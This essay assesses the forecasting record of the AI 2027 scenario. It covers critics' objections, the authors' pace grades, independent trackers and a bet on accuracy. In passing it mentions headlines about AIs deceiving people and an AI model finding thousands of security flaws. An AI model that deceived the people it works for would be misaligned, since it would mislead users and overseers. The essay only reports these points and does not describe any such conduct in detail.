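Kokotajlo's 2021 post seems to have earned AI 2027 more trust than anything the team did in 2024. Sun told him the post was part of why he had the credibility to write the sequel. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* (2025) described Kokotajlo's record as "shockingly accurate" and also mentioned that Lifland was part of a leading team of forecasters.

The Inference Magazine reviewer trusted the authors' abilities much more than their conclusion. The reviewer wrote that people could read AI 2027 as a forecast or as speculative fiction meant to convert them to the authors' beliefs, and recommended reading it both ways. The reviewer agreed that AI companies were on track to build a superhuman coder, but thought it could come at any time from 2027 to 2035, and said the scenario looked like "a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen".

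This was a common response. Lifland recalled people saying that AI 2027 was wrong but worth reading, which is also roughly Sun's view. Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's review, is more worried about AI than the authors are. He expected slightly slower progress, but he wrote that they "clearly did their homework", and he told lots of people to read it.

The supplements persuaded few of the critics who studied them. They did help the critics to say exactly what they disbelieved. The blogger Steve Newman read the takeoff supplement and objected to its claim that AIs could eventually make research 250 times as fast. He relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about jobs that people can only partly speed up. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

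1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If 1 per cent of the work stays at its old speed, the total can never reach 100 times, however fast the AIs do everything else. To reach 250 times, that share has to be below 0.4 per cent. Newman thought that at least one part of AI research would prove this stubborn.

AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt. He pointed out that the supplement applies the largest speedups to AIs that are better than the best human researchers at everything, so no task would still require humans. A bottleneck would have to come from something else, most likely computing power for experiments. He guessed that much better judgement about which experiments to run could make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful, though he based this on extrapolating well beyond the human range.

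Inference Magazine had made the objection that Greenblatt was asking for. Its reviewer calculated that in the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain has 200,000 superhuman coders but only the equivalent of 25 H100 chips per coder for running experiments. Researchers already spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and more coders would mostly lengthen the queue. The reviewer therefore thought superhuman coders would speed up research by a factor of between 1.2 and 3, whereas AI 2027 gives a factor of 5. The disagreement is unresolved, but it is much more useful than one about whether AI 2027 is science fiction.

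Lifland had a similar exchange with Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who thought the team had underestimated the gap between test scores and real work. Lifland pointed him to the timelines supplement, which estimates that gap. Philip replied that he had already read it, and that it left out two of his four main concerns and assumed away a third, the risk that something outside the industry would interrupt the supply of money and chips. He was also concerned that companies with valuable private data would ration it, leaving AIs with odd weaknesses in those companies' fields.

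The other steps have done less to persuade outsiders. Kokotajlo cited the named reviewers when a climate researcher asked for more quality control, but the reviewers' comments are private. The war games seem to persuade mainly the people who play them. Adler wrote that his session changed how he thinks about AI risk, but visitors to the website learn only that about 25 games took place.

Some critics, including titotal, see all this supporting material as a reason for suspicion, because it can make a guess look like strong evidence. They seem right about casual readers, who may notice that the supplements exist without reading them, but wrong about specialists. Newman and Philip trusted the forecast less after reading a supplement, which is how publishing the reasoning is supposed to work.

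### The record of the 2021 post

Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately took it back and listed three errors. In his 2021 post, Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that an AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which Alexander said had not happened.

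Still, Kokotajlo wrote the post 15 months before ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone outside the field had talked to an AI. Alexander thought someone who didn't check the date could take it for a somewhat garbled history of the years since. Sun gave two examples of what it got right: people can now type a sentence into a coding tool and get a personal website, and it's hard to tell whether headlines about AIs deceiving people are clickbait.

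Kokotajlo told her that he had been following the field in order to forecast it. He said he knew the trends and understood the technology well enough to guess how people would react to it a few years later. He added that he had also got a bunch of things wrong.

There are reasons to discount this record a little. Alexander was working on the sequel when he praised the original, and neither he nor Sun scored every claim in it. People also remember the post because it held up. Luck is a weak explanation for its accuracy, though, because very few people wrote year-by-year histories in 2021. If hundreds of bloggers had, the best of them would look impressive by luck alone.

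A bigger problem is that the post stops in 2026, before any intelligence explosion. It is good evidence that Kokotajlo can extend trends through fairly ordinary years, but much weaker evidence for the new story's account of 2027. Also, both of the errors on Alexander's list that involve dates predicted progress that was too slow, whereas AI 2027 has so far mostly predicted progress that was too fast.

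### What "65 per cent of the pace" means

The authors published their first grades on 12 February 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story, and judged most of the other predictions to be on pace.

A pace of 100 per cent means that events are happening as fast as in the story, and 50 per cent means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, after six months, so by valuation, progress was about a third as fast as in the story.

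| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest training run | Much larger than before | Probably nothing much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

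The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and got between 58 and 66 per cent. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. They preferred the first method because they care more about what AIs can do than about how many chips companies own. That method also gave the lower figure, which is reassuring because they were grading their own predictions.

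Their grade for the time horizon is more generous. Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 66 per cent of the pace on the graph the team originally showed people, which contained an error. The first comparison is fairer to the model, but readers in April 2025 had seen only that graph.

Comparing the pace of actual progress with the scenario hardly works for one measure, how much AI speeds up software research, because the team's estimate for early 2025 was already too high. METR then ran a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools. AI Futures Project explained in a comment that it had set its starting estimate too high because the METR study wasn't out yet. By the end of 2025, its estimate of the speedup was about what it had originally given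 for the start of the year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo converted the pace into dates by dividing the scenario's timeline, counted from publication, by 0.65. They treated the scenario's takeoff as lasting all of 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to December 2027. The same calculation moves its end from December 2027 to the middle of 2029. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this gave them a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

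In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again and estimated that real progress was moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo used about 75 per cent for his own forecast, which implied that coding would be automated in mid-2027. He gave this method little weight and moved his date only one month earlier because of it.

The team changed the list of predictions between the two grades. It removed the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing figures for late 2025. It made sense to drop forecasts whose dates had passed, but the two grades therefore measure different things, and the rise from 65 per cent isn't simply a result of AI catching up.

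A pace somewhat below 100 per cent is unsurprising, because a story made of likely steps tends to run fast. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 20 per cent chance of taking one month, a 50 per cent chance of taking two and a 30 per cent chance of taking six. An author who always picks the likeliest length will write a ten-month story. But the average step takes three months, so the real events will take 15 months on average, which is 67 per cent of the story's pace, even though the author made no mistake about any step. In his 2025 review for MIRI, Harms expected people to look back and find the scenario too fast because it had left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. He wished the authors had warned readers of this more visibly.

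### Grades from other people

Outsiders have judged the accuracy of AI 2027 about as favourably as its authors have. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post of October 2025, reported that the predictions for August had come true in September. It cited a score of 82 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, three points below the prediction. Commenters were less impressed. They argued that a one-month delay is large for a forecast made only four or five months ahead, and estimated that progress was anywhere from 20 per cent to more than 60 per cent slower than predicted. One objected that the 82 per cent came from letting the AI make many attempts in parallel and choosing the best.

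*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), whose author works on AI in Hamburg and has no connection with the team, follows 53 predictions. By spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead and ten as on track, which together make up 51 per cent. Four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. Among the 31 with a clear verdict, the success rate is 87 per cent. The author also wrote that most of the capability predictions were running behind, which is hard to reconcile with a total of four, so some of the late ones are probably listed as "emerging". The tracker isn't fully independent, since its author checks it against the AI Futures Project's own grades.

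According to the tracker, the dangers arrived before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. In the story, Agent-2 has dangerous hacking abilities in early 2027. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) makes the same comparison. It carries some weight because FutureSearch's forecasters had publicly argued that the scenario moved too fast. They had also found it far-fetched, but a year later they thought many of its details were uncomfortably close to reality. They moved their median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031, and still considered March 2027 unlikely.

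Some of the parallels are loose, though. In AI 2027, the company sidelines or fires people who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch treats a dispute from February 2026 as a version of this, in which the American defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A judge later blocked the decision. Both events involve a government and a dispute about safety, but a reader in 2025 would not have predicted from the story that a company would be the one punished. A story this detailed gives readers many chances to find resemblances later, and FutureSearch admitted that it couldn't measure how many details were right.

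Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, analyses a survey that allows a rough comparison with AI 2027. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, its respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81. AI 2027's forecast for the benchmark was further off, even though it was for an earlier date. On revenue, the respondents' forecast for the AI companies combined was too low by a factor of about two, while AI 2027 was within about 10 per cent for the leading company. This weakens Inference Magazine's objection that the story's revenue figures were far too aggressive, at least for 2025. AI 2027 therefore did worse than the survey on one measure and better on the other, which is a weak result for months of extra work.

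### Why these are the easy years

The team wrote the chapters on 2025 and 2026 mostly by extrapolating trends, and many people who reject the rest of the story would have made similar forecasts. One sceptic commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027* said that his expectations only start to differ much from the scenario at the beginning of 2027, when Agent-2 nearly automates AI research, so events in 2025 could not have shown whether he or the team was right.

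Suppose believers in the scenario gave a 70 per cent chance that 2025 would go roughly as it did, and sceptics gave 60 per cent. Someone who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the believers were right should have raised that to about 23 per cent by the end of the year. If 2027 goes as the scenario describes, that person should change their mind almost completely, because sceptics consider such a 2027 very unlikely.

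The war games' effect on accuracy is still untested, since the team used them for the events of 2027. A reader of the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out a similar gap in grading what the scenario says about the AIs' goals. Unlike a test score, a claim that an AI is aligned can't be graded until something goes wrong.

There are already a few results on politics and competition, where the team had neither trends nor models and relied on judgement. They are worse than the results on technology:

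- In mid-2026 of the story, China's leaders pool the country's AI research. In August 2026 the team said this didn't seem to have happened, although it still considered its estimate of China's technical lag about right.
- OpenBrain's American rivals are at least three months behind it. The real companies have been much closer together.
- The team's worst miss was on public concern about AI. In April 2025 Philip had objected that the public would react more strongly to AI hackers than the story allowed. AI Futures Project defended its forecast that only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, noting that climate change got just 1 per cent. By August 2026, the survey it was using to measure public concern still showed no rise.

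Harms had objected to the first two within weeks of publication. He wrote that it was very wrong to give one company a lead of three months or more, and doubted that China would suddenly "wake up". AI Futures Project replied to the first point that most industries have a technological leader and that a small lead would grow quickly in an intelligence explosion. Harms wrongly expected companies to keep publishing their best models; in April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Still, one outside reader quickly spotted two of the main misses, even though more than 100 people had commented on the draft. Either nobody raised these points in December 2024, or the team heard them and wasn't convinced.

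### Kulveit's bet

Jan Kulveit has bet that AI 2027 will prove less accurate than the 2021 post, and the result will be a test of how the extra work affected accuracy. If the judges decide in April 2028 that AI 2027 has been at least as accurate, he pays the team $800. Otherwise, the team pays him $100. The judges will be some combination of Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth, and the three best AIs of the day.

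At these odds, the team comes out ahead on average if AI 2027 has more than an 11 per cent chance of being as accurate as Kokotajlo's older post. Kokotajlo evidently thought it did. Whoever wrote the announcement on the AI Futures Project's own blog disagreed, complaining that the team was "basically giving money away to Jan", and so apparently put the chance below 11 per cent.

AI 2027 attempts something much harder than the 2021 post, which covers five years in which AI improved steadily. By April 2028, the judges will be grading a story in which AI has gone from a helpful programmer to superintelligence in under a year. If AI 2027 loses, the extra work may have improved it a great deal, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of the subject.

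A better test would compare forecasts of the same years that took different amounts of work. The scenarios that people wrote in three hours at the workshop Kokotajlo described to Sun may include some suitable forecasts. If the participants agreed to lift the confidentiality rule, someone could grade their scenarios alongside AI 2027.
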